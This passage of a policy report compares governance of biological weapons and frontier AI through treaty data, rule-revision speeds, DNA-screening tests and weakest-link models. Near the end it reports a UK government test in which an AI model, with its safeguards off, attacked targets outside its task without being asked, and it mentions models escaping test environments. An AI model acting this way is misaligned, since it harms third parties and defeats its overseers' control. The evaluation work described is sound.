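Some of these results are hard to interpret. Cerutti concludes that countries with lower military investment are readier to join, but the measure of national capabilities also includes energy use, iron and steel production, and total and urban population, so a populous industrial country would score highly even with a modest army. She expected insecure states to keep their options open and protected ones to join, but the findings on nuclear threats and nuclear allies show the reverse.

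She attributes low participation in poorer countries mainly to a lack of capacity. However, her two models give conflicting results on whether higher national income goes with joining more or fewer agreements, which weakens that explanation. She also suggests that these governments may doubt the major powers' promises to disarm, or the BWC's promise of scientific cooperation.

### Who sends in the yearly declarations

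Ratifying a treaty is easier for a state than reporting on its laboratories every year. In 1986, BWC parties agreed to exchange information as a confidence-building measure, and experts settled the details the following year. The annual reporting forms now cover high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, national laws and past weapons work.

Between 65 and 72 states submitted these declarations each year from 2012 to 2016, the last year in Cerutti's counts. The highest total, 72 in 2015, was less than half of the BWC's members. Governments made only 33 to 44 per cent of the declarations public, so an outside researcher could have read roughly 20 to 30 each year.

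By comparison, 177 states had sent at least one report under Resolution 1540 by the end of 2016. Cerutti attributes this partly to the resolution's legal force, since the BWC declarations are only a political commitment. But the real difference is smaller than these totals imply, because a state needed only one report to be counted under Resolution 1540, whereas the BWC count starts again every year.

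Governments that do not submit declarations have told the BWC's support unit little about why. Some probably lack the technical staff to complete the forms. Others may have something to hide, or may see no benefit because they cannot analyse declarations written in several languages and the support unit has no mandate to do it for them.

A missing declaration has several plausible explanations, so it is weak evidence of a secret programme. A submitted declaration is also weak evidence that no programme exists, because the forms record what facilities a country has but reveal much less about how it uses them. If more states submitted declarations, the regime would be more open, but this would not show that fewer states were working on weapons.

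### What happened to weapons programmes

Cerutti took her weapons data from *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014), an article on whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones. For each state and year, the data record whether the state possessed biological weapons and whether it was pursuing them, meaning that it was actively trying to acquire the ability to produce and stockpile them.

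Horowitz and Narang found that membership of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was associated with a lower risk of pursuing biological weapons. Cerutti calls this strong evidence that a growing norm discouraged governments from seeking them. But she found no statistically significant link between pursuit and either a state's own ratification of the BWC or its embeddedness in the wider regime complex.

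These results do not necessarily conflict, because Horowitz and Narang measured BWC membership as the share of all states that had joined. That share is the same for every country in a given year, including countries outside the treaty. Their result therefore means that pursuit was less likely in years when a larger share of states had joined, and does not show that members were less likely than non-members to pursue weapons.

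The share of states in the BWC also grew over time, while many other changes, such as the end of the Cold War or a general loss of military interest, might have made biological weapons less attractive. A regression cannot easily separate the effect of the treaty's growth from theirs.

In the models that fitted the data reasonably well, states that took part more in the regime complex were more likely to possess biological weapons. Cerutti suggests that some governments joined agreements while breaking the basic ban. She adds that the main possessors ended their programmes either before they signed the BWC or long afterwards.

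Russia and China both joined over 70 per cent of the agreements open to them, and Horowitz and Narang list both as possessing biological weapons for decades. Large states have diplomats to negotiate agreements and scientists to run weapons programmes, so a state can join many agreements and keep its weapons without the agreements having encouraged it to do so.

Cerutti still thinks that more governments would have pursued these weapons without the regime complex. She points out that countries became richer, the technology became cheaper, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty gave states without nuclear weapons a reason to look for an alternative. Yet by her figures, no more than 10 per cent of states were active in the field at any one time.

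This is a reasonable conjecture, but the low number has other possible explanations. Biological weapons may have been difficult to make or of little use to most armies. Cerutti discusses research suggesting that such work depends on practical skills that scientists cannot learn from published papers. She accepts that nobody can credibly estimate how many programmes there would have been without the regime.

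### How many programmes there really were

Cerutti counts 21 states that pursued biological weapons between 1945 and 2000, nine of them after ratifying the BWC, but both figures are uncertain.

*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), another doctoral thesis, examines Horowitz and Narang's data in detail and reprints their table. The table lists 21 countries, including 16 that pursued the weapons and 11 that possessed them, with some in both groups. Cerutti's count of 21 therefore seems to include states that the table lists only as possessors.

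Poor Toulabi criticises Horowitz and Narang for not defining pursuit and possession clearly, and for relying heavily on allegations from the US government. As a result, he argues, their data on chemical and biological weapons mix countries that had offensive programmes with countries that had only defensive ones or did no weapons work. The BWC permits defensive research, which can be hard to tell from weapons work.

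The nine states that Cerutti says were active after ratification show how much depends on individual judgements:

| State | Cerutti's classification | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Possessed weapons | The programme is well documented, mainly through people who worked in it |
| China | Possessed weapons | Poor Toulabi finds the cited sources inadequate or inconsistent |
| Cuba, Laos and Vietnam | Pursued weapons | Horowitz and Narang relied mainly or only on one list of allegations |
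| Libya | Pursued weapons | British and American experts later found that the suspected programme had not existed |
| Iraq | Pursued weapons | A US report concluded that Iraq had ended its programmes about a decade before the 2003 invasion, but the data show pursuit until 2000 |
| Iran | Pursued weapons | Poor Toulabi finds the cited sources inadequate or inconsistent |
| North Korea | Pursued weapons | Horowitz and Narang's table says that it possessed them from 1988 |

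Horowitz and Narang's entries for Cuba, Laos and Vietnam are based on a list from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The list recorded countries that earlier publications had named, and the office warned that it was "in no way to be considered authoritative". The list gave no dates, but Horowitz and Narang recorded all three countries as pursuing biological weapons from 1988 to 1993.

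The list of nine states may also be incomplete. South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975, and Horowitz and Narang's table shows it with biological weapons from 1976 to 1993, but Cerutti does not include it. The sources also disagree about 2000, the end of the period. Cerutti reports four states with programmes that year, while the table that Poor Toulabi reprints shows nine pursuing or possessing the weapons. Poor Toulabi found that Horowitz and Narang had published three versions of their data, and that the file they used for their statistics omitted some countries in their tables.

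False allegations against members make the BWC look less effective than it was. If Cuba, Laos, Vietnam and Libya had no programmes, four of the nine apparent violations did not happen. Undiscovered programmes in member states would make the BWC look more effective than it was, and members may have hidden theirs especially carefully because discovery would show that they had broken a treaty. Researchers who rely on American sources may also overlook work by governments friendly to the United States, a bias that other scholars have found in data on nuclear weapons.

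Poor Toulabi compiled new data for 1946–2010 and found noticeably fewer states with chemical or biological programmes. He also tested Horowitz and Narang's finding that acquiring nuclear weapons makes states less likely to seek chemical or biological ones, but neither pursuing nor possessing nuclear weapons had a significant effect in his data.

In a separate analysis, he looked for combinations of conditions that consistently preceded the start or end of a programme. Membership of the chemical weapons treaty was enough on its own to explain why some countries ended their chemical programmes. For biological weapons, he emphasises domestic unrest, changes of regime and threats from abroad.

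This contrast fits the argument that inspections make a treaty more effective, since only the chemical treaty has them. But some governments had probably decided to disarm before they joined, so their membership may be a result of that decision rather than the reason for it.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Cerutti adapted her embeddedness measure from Jeffrey Kaplow's research on nuclear agreements. He found a similar pattern of participation. The average share of these agreements that states had joined was stable from the 1970s, even as the number of agreements grew rapidly.

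In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) regards the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a surprising success. His earlier work suggests how having many agreements could help, even if none changes what a government wants. Almost every state has joined the main nuclear treaty, so membership does little to distinguish committed states from reluctant ones. A state that also accepts several more demanding agreements gives others better evidence of its intentions. If that evidence reassures its neighbours, they have less reason to seek weapons themselves.

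On this view, it matters less that the states that join would mostly have behaved well anyway, because joining helps others identify them. The argument applies less well to biology, because the BWC has no inspectors who might expose a government that joins agreements while hiding a weapons programme. The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme while it was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, which receive other states' ratifications. A neighbour that relied on its record of joining agreements would have been badly misled.

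### Why the figures cannot show cause and effect

Governments choose which agreements to join, and those that never wanted biological weapons give up very little by joining. Comparing members with non-members can therefore mislead. Suppose only 20 of 100 states want biological weapons, and half of those 20 start a programme whether or not they have joined the treaty. All 80 uninterested states join, as do ten of the interested ones. Five of the 90 members then start a programme, compared with five of the ten non-members, even though the treaty has no effect.

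| | States | Programmes | Share with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| Non-members | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Members appear nine times less likely to have a weapons programme, although joining did not change any state's behaviour. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing states with similar wealth, rivals and political systems, but they cannot directly observe whether a government wanted the weapons before it joined.

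A real effect could also be too small to detect. If joining agreements had persuaded five governments not to start programmes, the total for 1945–2000 would have been 21 instead of 26, a difference that the doubtful cases could easily hide. Data with an entry for every country and year also contain less independent information than the number of entries suggests. Horowitz and Narang's table lists 36 consecutive years of pursuit or possession for North Korea, but these describe one continuing effort rather than 36 independent decisions. Cerutti's failure to find a link between embeddedness and pursuit is therefore not good evidence that none exists.

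Cerutti recorded which agreements states had joined up to 2014, but most of the other data end in 2000, before the Proliferation Security Initiative, Resolution 1540 and the current International Health Regulations. Her regressions on weapons programmes therefore cannot test whether these measures worked, although they make up much of the present web of prevention.

### Why AI has no comparable data

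The outcome measured in the biological weapons data is fairly clear, because the BWC defines what governments must not do. Governments have not agreed on a similar prohibition for AI, so researchers have no shared standard for deciding which models or uses count as failures. They could count harmful incidents instead, but the totals would depend heavily on what developers looked for and disclosed, as was the case with the testing breaches of 2026.

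Comparing countries would also reveal little about frontier AI, because almost every country outside the United States and China would have no dangerous frontier models, whichever agreements it had joined. Many of the agreements are too new to have a record, whereas Cerutti had decades of ratifications to study.

Researchers could instead compare developers by recording which safety commitments each company had made and whether outside testers later found that it had released a model without the promised safeguards. They would still have very few cases, and a company could avoid a recorded violation by rewriting its commitment before the release.

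## Whether many institutions learn and adapt faster

Supporters of polycentric governance make two claims about how institutions learn and adapt, and often treat them as one. The first, experimentation, is that different institutions try different rules and the better rules spread. The second, adaptability, is that institutions change their rules when the problem changes. Researchers can check how quickly institutions change their rules, because most institutions publish dated texts.

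Many institutions can learn faster than one without adapting faster, or the reverse. A single agency that revises its only rule every six months adapts without comparing different rules, and fifty governments can keep fifty different rules for decades without learning from each other.

### What an experiment in governance needs

Elinor Ostrom regarded every policy as an experiment, but people learn from a policy only under certain conditions. Four seem necessary:

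- real variation, so that the rules differ in substance and not only in wording;
- comparable measurement, so that a good result in one place means the same as a good result in another;
- published failures, because institutions otherwise repeat each other's mistakes;
- a route for adoption, so that somebody who sees a better rule can put it into force.

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, describe an arrangement that would supply all four. They call it experimentalist governance, and it works as a cycle:

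1. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups, set provisional goals and ways to measure progress.
2. Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare them with the results of other methods.
4. Everyone revises the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of the comparison.

The third step distinguishes this approach from leaving institutions alone. A government that does not share its results is not taking part in an experiment in this sense, even if its rules are unusual.

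Forestry comes close to the model. After governments failed to agree on a forest convention, environmental groups and businesses created the Forest Stewardship Council in the early 1990s to certify timber from well-managed forests. Industry set up rival schemes under an umbrella body, the PEFC. Retailers, government purchasing agencies and trade associations then publicly compared the schemes. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, this pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards and the Council to make certification cheaper and more practical, though the two sides still differed on important points. The buyers had a reason to compare labels and could act on the results by choosing which timber to buy.

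Sabel and Zeitlin did not claim that such arrangements generally succeed. Many of their international examples were new in 2011, and they were unsure how well these would work. They also accepted that participants with very different views may never agree on common goals, and that one powerful participant may be able to veto everyone else's proposals.

### What climate experiments changed

Climate policy offers some of the best evidence on whether experiments spread, because cities, regions and companies have run many small trials. *Experiments in climate governance* (Kivimaa, Hildén and colleagues, 2017) reviews research published between 2009 and 2015 and finds detailed accounts of 29 experiments, from low-energy housing in Denmark to biogas plants in Indian villages. Two or three people coded each article separately, and the review treats the results they disagreed on as uncertain.

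| What changed | Experiments where the change was clear | Experiments where it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How people discussed the problem | 20 | 7 |
| Technology | 17 | 4 |
| Buildings or infrastructure | 15 | 4 |
| Policies or institutions | 13 | 5 |
| Business practices | 12 | 7 |
| Markets | 8 | 7 |
| Habits of consumers or citizens | 8 | 1 |

Thirteen policy changes came out of the 29 experiments, but most were direct products of the experiment, such as a new way of planning one district. Kivimaa and colleagues found only weak signs that other places repeated the experiments, and adoption into mainstream policy was the rarest result. Among the exceptions, a Finnish network of carbon-neutral municipalities expanded, and a second network copied its model. Kivimaa and colleagues warned that without critical evaluation, experiments could become a "political Potemkin village" that hides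 the need for real policy change.

*The roles and unexplored potential of policy experimentation in climate adaptation governance* (Cosoveanu, Hegger and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 27 papers on adapting to climate change. The policy experiments in those papers contributed mainly to social learning and much less to direct changes in policy.

These reviews may underestimate how far experiments spread, because many researchers wrote about a trial soon after it took place. Research on policies that did spread has the opposite bias. *Diffusion* (2018), a chapter in a book on polycentric climate governance, points out that scholars tend to study policies that many governments adopted quickly. Such cases are rare and easy to notice, so focusing on them can make policies seem to spread more often than they do.

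The same chapter lists four reasons governments may copy each other's policies: they learn from the results, want to conform with other states, come under pressure from powerful ones, or compete for trade and investment. Only the first supports the claim about experimentation, because the others don't depend on whether the policy works. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's law on frontier AI in December 2025, after agreeing to bring it closer to California's. California's law did not take effect until January 2026, so New York adopted parts of its approach before anyone could know whether they worked.

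Experiments can also favour whoever designs them. *Experimentation*, by Voß and Schroth, traces the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's system of carbon credits, to pilot projects. In the late 1980s electricity companies paid for tree planting in Guatemala, and projects to save energy in Mexico followed. Governments were still arguing about whether such schemes should prioritise fairness, technology transfer or low cost. The experts who ran the pilots measured how far emissions fell for each dollar invested, which in practice settled the argument in favour of low cost, and in 2001 governments adopted a design that suited private investors. A decade of trials helped to spread a flawed system that governments later struggled to repair.

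AI developers have similar influence when they choose the tests and thresholds in their own safety frameworks. A company may truthfully report that it passed every test even though it left out the ones it would have failed.

### How quickly biology's institutions revise their rules

The Australia Group updates its lists of controlled organisms and equipment fairly often. Its members meet at a yearly plenary and usually once more between plenaries. Licensing officials can agree on most list changes without returning to the plenary, and the group has sometimes used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) finds that the group agrees on list changes more consistently than the three other international export control groups.

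The Australia Group has continued to update its export control lists. Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024) reports a June 2024 revision "in response to emerging threats". The group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) is dated 1 October 2025, and its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) is dated 27 March 2026. The June 2026 plenary agreed on further updates.

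A revised Australia Group list has no legal force until governments change their own rules, which adds a delay. The Federal Register's *Implementation of the Understandings Reached at the June 2004 Australia Group Plenary* (2004) put decisions from June into American rules on 29 December, about six months later. The United States took until 2015 to publish *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions*. Part of that rule merged two lists without changing which organisms they covered, so not all of the delay mattered.

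The parties to the BWC have changed much less. In 2022 their review conference agreed to work on strengthening the treaty, including its compliance, verification, and mechanisms for reviewing science and for technical cooperation. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that the working group moved from general debate to drafting in 2025, but procedural disputes stopped it from adopting a substantive final report. That year's meeting of the parties could not agree on substantive outcomes either. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026) was still urging progress on everything the review conference had identified.

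The comparison is not entirely fair to the BWC. The Australia Group consists of 42 countries and the EU, which broadly agree with one another, and Russia is not a member. The BWC has 190 parties, including governments that accuse each other of breaking it. Both decide by consensus, so the difference probably comes from who has to agree and on what. Adding a virus to a list serves a purpose that every member of the Australia Group already accepts, while inspections would give BWC parties a new duty. The BWC also needs fewer revisions, because its ban does not depend on a list.

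The Australia Group, too, is slow to change its own structure. Brockmann notes that it has had no major reform in ten years, despite repeated calls for one. A small group with a shared purpose can update technical details quickly but may still be slow to change its own powers.

The group adapts without running experiments. All its members use the same lists, and many other countries copy them, so nobody can compare the results of different lists.

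### A shared test of DNA screening

DNA synthesis companies showed how institutions can learn from a common test. The Paraphrase Project, led by Microsoft researchers, examined whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software would not recognise. The software missed thousands of them, according to Microsoft's summary of the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

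The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop updates, which the team then deployed. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that in a second trial the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the sequences of greatest concern. All the proteins were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

This project met the conditions for learning unusually well. The researchers ran the same test on several screening tools and published the failure, and the suppliers could install a correction without waiting for a treaty or a law. Microsoft's first report on the problem is dated 27 October 2023. The study appeared in *Science* less than two years later, on 2 October 2025, when the updates were already in use.

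Publishing a failure can also help an attacker. The team withheld sensitive details and let the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, decide who may see them. Other fields could copy this arrangement, since a developer that finds a way around an AI model's safeguards faces much the same problem. However, fewer outsiders can then check the results.

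*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, describes the work as cooperation across several sectors. No central authority ordered it, which supports the argument for many centres. But having many suppliers did not prevent the weakness, because existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The suppliers' screening improved because one team gave them a common test and helped them respond to it. The update protects people only where a supplier installs it, and it does not settle who must screen orders.

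### How long AI rules take

The time AI rules take to come into effect varies widely. The table below shows the time from the formal proposal, or the start of talks, to the date when the main duties apply.

| Rule | Start | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework, third version | The company decides | 24 February 2026 | No outside approval needed |
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
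| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier AI | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | February 2023 | 1 January 2026 | 34 months |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | Opened for signature in September 2024 | 29 months, before ratification |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |

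The date for Anthropic comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (April 2026), and the date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The dates for high-risk systems come from The National Law Review's July 2026 report on the EU amendment.

The rules do very different things, so the table compares only their speed. California's law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Illinois law bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and has little to do with frontier models.

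The 12-month figure for California also leaves out an earlier attempt. Legislators introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. The process took about 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047. California learned from the failed bill, but this learning happened within one state.

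Published estimates of AI progress suggest how much could change during such waits. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. LaForge and colleagues cite an older estimate that the computing power used in training had doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

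A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a wait of *T* months. The next table applies this formula to three of the waits, including the EU's 16-month postponement of its first group of high-risk duties.

| Wait | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (California) | 4 times | 7 times | 17 times |
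| 16 months (EU delay) | 6 times | 14 times | 44 times |
| 22 months (New York) | 11 times | 38 times | 180 times |

The wide range is a good reason not to rely on any single figure. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and in May 2026 it said its current tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. A model that can handle tasks ten times as long is also not necessarily ten times as dangerous. But even on the slowest estimate, the length of tasks that models could manage grew nearly fourfold between the date a senator introduced California's bill and the date the law applied.

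A duty to report serious incidents does not go out of date each time models improve, because it applies to weak and strong models alike. Rules that depend on a number, such as the amount of computing power used in training, go out of date faster. Legislators have tried to allow for this. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new act, and a California agency has to recommend updates to the main definitions in the state's AI law every year from 2027.

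### Rules that are easy to change

Institutions that can tighten a rule quickly can often loosen it quickly too. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026. The original act took more than three years, partly because a whole act is longer than an amendment. The delay had some justification, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The same amendment also tightened the rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

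Company frameworks are the easiest rules to change. A developer can add a safeguard the day after an accident. It can also drop a promise when a competitor catches up, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not prevent the developer from weakening its rules.

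The Australia Group's consensus rule gives more protection against loosening, because a single member can stop the group from removing an organism, but a single member can also stop it from adding one. A better design for dangerous technologies might let an institution tighten a rule at once but require a waiting period and outside review to relax it. Developers would object that they could get stuck with a mistaken precaution, and they would sometimes be right. For risks that could kill large numbers of people, that seems less harmful than relaxing a necessary precaution too soon.

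### Who compares the results

The Council on Foreign Relations commentary describes the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries as building incompatible AI rules, but the variation is smaller than it looks for frontier developers, because the same few companies operate in most of these places. California gives them 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours. A company covered by both will probably work to the shorter deadline, and nobody will then be able to tell which state's rule works better.

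Government institutes have begun to produce comparable measurements of models. An international network of AI institutes, launched in November 2024, has run several joint testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes one led by Singapore, in which participants tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated graders both varied with the language and the type of harm. A later exercise on AI agents focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models.

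Individual institutes also compare models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK's institute tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off for Astra. Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

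These exercises show which models behave worse and which tests are unreliable, but not which rules make developers more careful. The UN panel found that people have rarely tested governance frameworks, which suggests that nobody regularly tests which rules work. Company frameworks might be the best place to start, because they differ more than the laws do and each applies to one developer. An institute could record what each company promised, run the same tests on all their models, and publish the results side by side. Large customers could then act on the comparison, as timber buyers did.

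### When a failure cannot be undone

Kivimaa and colleagues define governance experiments as field trials that are limited in time and scale and reversible during the trial. A city can test a new parking rule this way because it can restore the old one. A rule that might allow a contagious organism to escape or an AI model to be posted online is not suitable for such a trial, because nobody can recall the organism or every copy of the model.

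Trial and error is also poor at detecting rare disasters. Suppose that ten countries follow a strict rule, under which each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance that at least one of them has a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

Five of the countries now try a looser rule, under which the chance is 1 per cent each. The combined yearly risk rises to

1 − (0.999^5 × 0.99^5) ≈ 5.4%

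If the catastrophe would spread across borders, the five cautious countries share this extra risk. But they would probably learn very little from the experiment. The chance that the five looser countries get through a decade without a catastrophe is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. In that case, the looser rule would look just as safe as the strict one, and probably cheaper, so other countries might copy it.

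Supporters of experimentation reasonably reply that institutions can learn from near misses and small failures. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are 100 lesser breaches, such as a leak that staff contain in time. In the same example, the five countries with the looser rule would have about 50 breaches in a decade, and the five with the strict rule would have about 5. Anyone who saw both figures would notice the difference long before a disaster.

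Governments and companies have learned from failures before. In the late 1980s, the discovery that Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant led to much stronger export controls. Some village energy projects in India collapsed over disputes about fuel and ownership, but Kivimaa and colleagues note that such partial failures can inform later projects elsewhere. The screening study found a weakness through a deliberate test rather than through an attack.

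Learning from breaches depends on people reporting them, on the reports being shared, and on the breaches resembling the disaster that people fear. The incident-reporting rules in California's and New York's AI laws may therefore matter more than the rest of those laws. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the reports. But a laboratory's record of spills is weak evidence of whether a government is secretly building a weapon, and minor errors by today's AI models may not predict how a much more capable model would fail.

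Finally, people have to treat a near miss as a failure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttles' booster rockets. Because every earlier flight had returned safely, managers came to accept the damage. A developer whose models have escaped from several test environments without causing serious harm could make the same mistake.

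## Whether gaps and weak common standards follow from fragmentation

Differences between rules may help institutions learn, but they also let someone who wants to avoid a rule look for a place without one. Critics therefore expect fragmentation to leave gaps and lower standards. Biosecurity and AI both have many gaps and weak standards, but some of the weakest texts have come from a single forum that nearly every country belongs to.

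### The lowest dike

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the weakest-link problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a round island on which each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so if *x* is the height of each dike, the protection that everyone gets is

min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Other public goods depend on the total effort, or on the single best effort. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful attempt, but smallpox eradication had to succeed everywhere because the disease could return from any country that still had cases.

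In Hirshleifer's weakest-link example, islanders with similar means have good reason to match the height of each other's dikes without any authority over them. If the neighbours' dikes are two metres high, a resident gains nothing by building to three, but stopping at one exposes everyone, including that resident, to flooding. Problems arise when a resident cannot afford a dike or does not mind being flooded. In the smallpox campaign, richer countries helped to pay for vaccination in poorer ones, which directly improved protection where it was weakest.

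A company that sells DNA without checking its orders is harder to deal with. It keeps the payment, while any harm will probably fall on other people, so it has no similar reason to check orders as carefully as its competitors do.

Suppose ten suppliers each have a 90 per cent chance of applying a screening rule, independently of each other. The chance that all ten apply it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attacker who can try them all therefore has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that does not screen.

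| Number of suppliers | All screen, if each does so with 90% probability | All screen, if each does so with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

If every order had to pass ten independent checks, each 90 per cent reliable, only one dangerous order in ten billion would get through. An attacker who could choose which one of the ten to face would be far more likely to succeed, even though the number and quality of the checks are the same.

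Sharing information can change this, even if no supplier becomes more careful. If suppliers keep their refusals to themselves, the attacker can try each in turn and succeeds 65 per cent of the time. If the first supplier to refuse alerts the other nine and the police, the attacker succeeds only when the first supplier approached is lax, which happens 10 per cent of the time. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system that lets DNA suppliers share data about suspicious customers. On these figures, that could help more than a modest improvement in each company's screening.

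### Three failures with different remedies

People often use "gap" for three separate failures. In a coverage gap, no body has a rule on the subject. In an implementation failure, a rule exists but governments or companies do not carry it out. In a race to the bottom, governments or companies lower their standards, or decline to raise them, because they fear losing business or a strategic lead to less careful competitors.

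Closing a coverage gap requires a new rule or a wider mandate. Either change will do little for a country that already has the duty but needs help getting the lawyers, inspectors or money to carry it out. Neither legal change nor such help stops a race to the bottom, because the participants may understand the rule and be able to afford to comply.

Fragmentation can hide a coverage gap, since each institution may assume that another deals with the subject. It can also worsen an implementation failure when a small government has to report to several bodies. But a race to the bottom requires only two competitors with no authority over both, regardless of how many institutions there are.

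### When competition lowers standards and when it raises them

Take two countries, A and B, whose companies compete. Each government chooses strict or lax safety rules. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 from lax rules and 3 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 2 from lax rules and 1 from strict ones. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, although both would get 3 if both were strict.

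Now suppose a third country has a large market and admits only companies that meet strict rules. Losing that market lowers a lax country's payoff by 2.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Strict rules are now better for each country whatever the other does. In these tables lax rules bring an advantage of 1, so the market has this effect whenever losing it lowers a country's payoff by more than 1.

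David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers built cars to meet them because they needed Californian buyers. In 1990 Congress brought national standards up to California's. German carmakers already made cleaner cars for the American market, so they had more reason than some of their competitors to support stricter rules in Europe.

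The effect requires a large market, a rule that applies to the product crossing the border, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in two. Car emissions rules can meet these conditions because the exhaust system is fitted at the factory. DNA screening is easier to split up, because a supplier could screen orders from a strict country and not from others. The strict country could prevent this by admitting only suppliers that screen orders from every country, though other governments might object to such a rule as interference in their trade.

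AI falls between these two cases. A developer trains a model once, so a rule about security during training affects everyone who later uses it. Safeguards on the finished product can vary by country, and a developer can avoid a strict market. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal model from the European Union because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

### What states have done under Resolution 1540

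Resolution 1540 closed a coverage gap almost completely by requiring every state to have laws that keep biological weapons from non-state actors. The remaining problem is mostly that states fail to implement the requirement.

The Security Council's committee on the resolution records what each country has done in a matrix of possible measures, such as a law against making biological weapons or a licence requirement for exporting pathogens. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016), the review that ended that year found that recorded measures of all kinds had increased by seven per cent in five years, with large differences between regions and between types of weapon. The committee had received just 14 requests for help in that time.

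Measures on biological weapons still lagged at the next review. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022) quoted a background paper which found that states had 61 per cent of the possible measures on nuclear weapons, 58 per cent of those on chemical weapons and 50 per cent of those on biological weapons. Because these are shares of measures, 50 per cent could mean that half the world's countries have every measure and the rest have none, or that every country has half of them. The first situation would be much more useful to an attacker looking for the weakest country.

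Some laws were also written for purposes other than security. In *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Mely Caballero-Anthony explains that Asian countries passed biosafety laws in the 1990s mainly out of concern about genetically modified organisms. Many added security measures only after the September 2001 attacks and the SARS epidemic that followed. A country can therefore have a working biosafety law that does little about deliberate misuse.

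In November 2025 the committee's chair told the Security Council that states had made significant progress but that full implementation remained a long-term task, according to a statement published by the United Nations. UNODA (2026) reports that the committee has begun to update its matrices and has asked states for new information by the end of May 2026. The next full review is due in 2027, and until it appears, the 2022 shares are the latest basis for comparing the three types of weapon.

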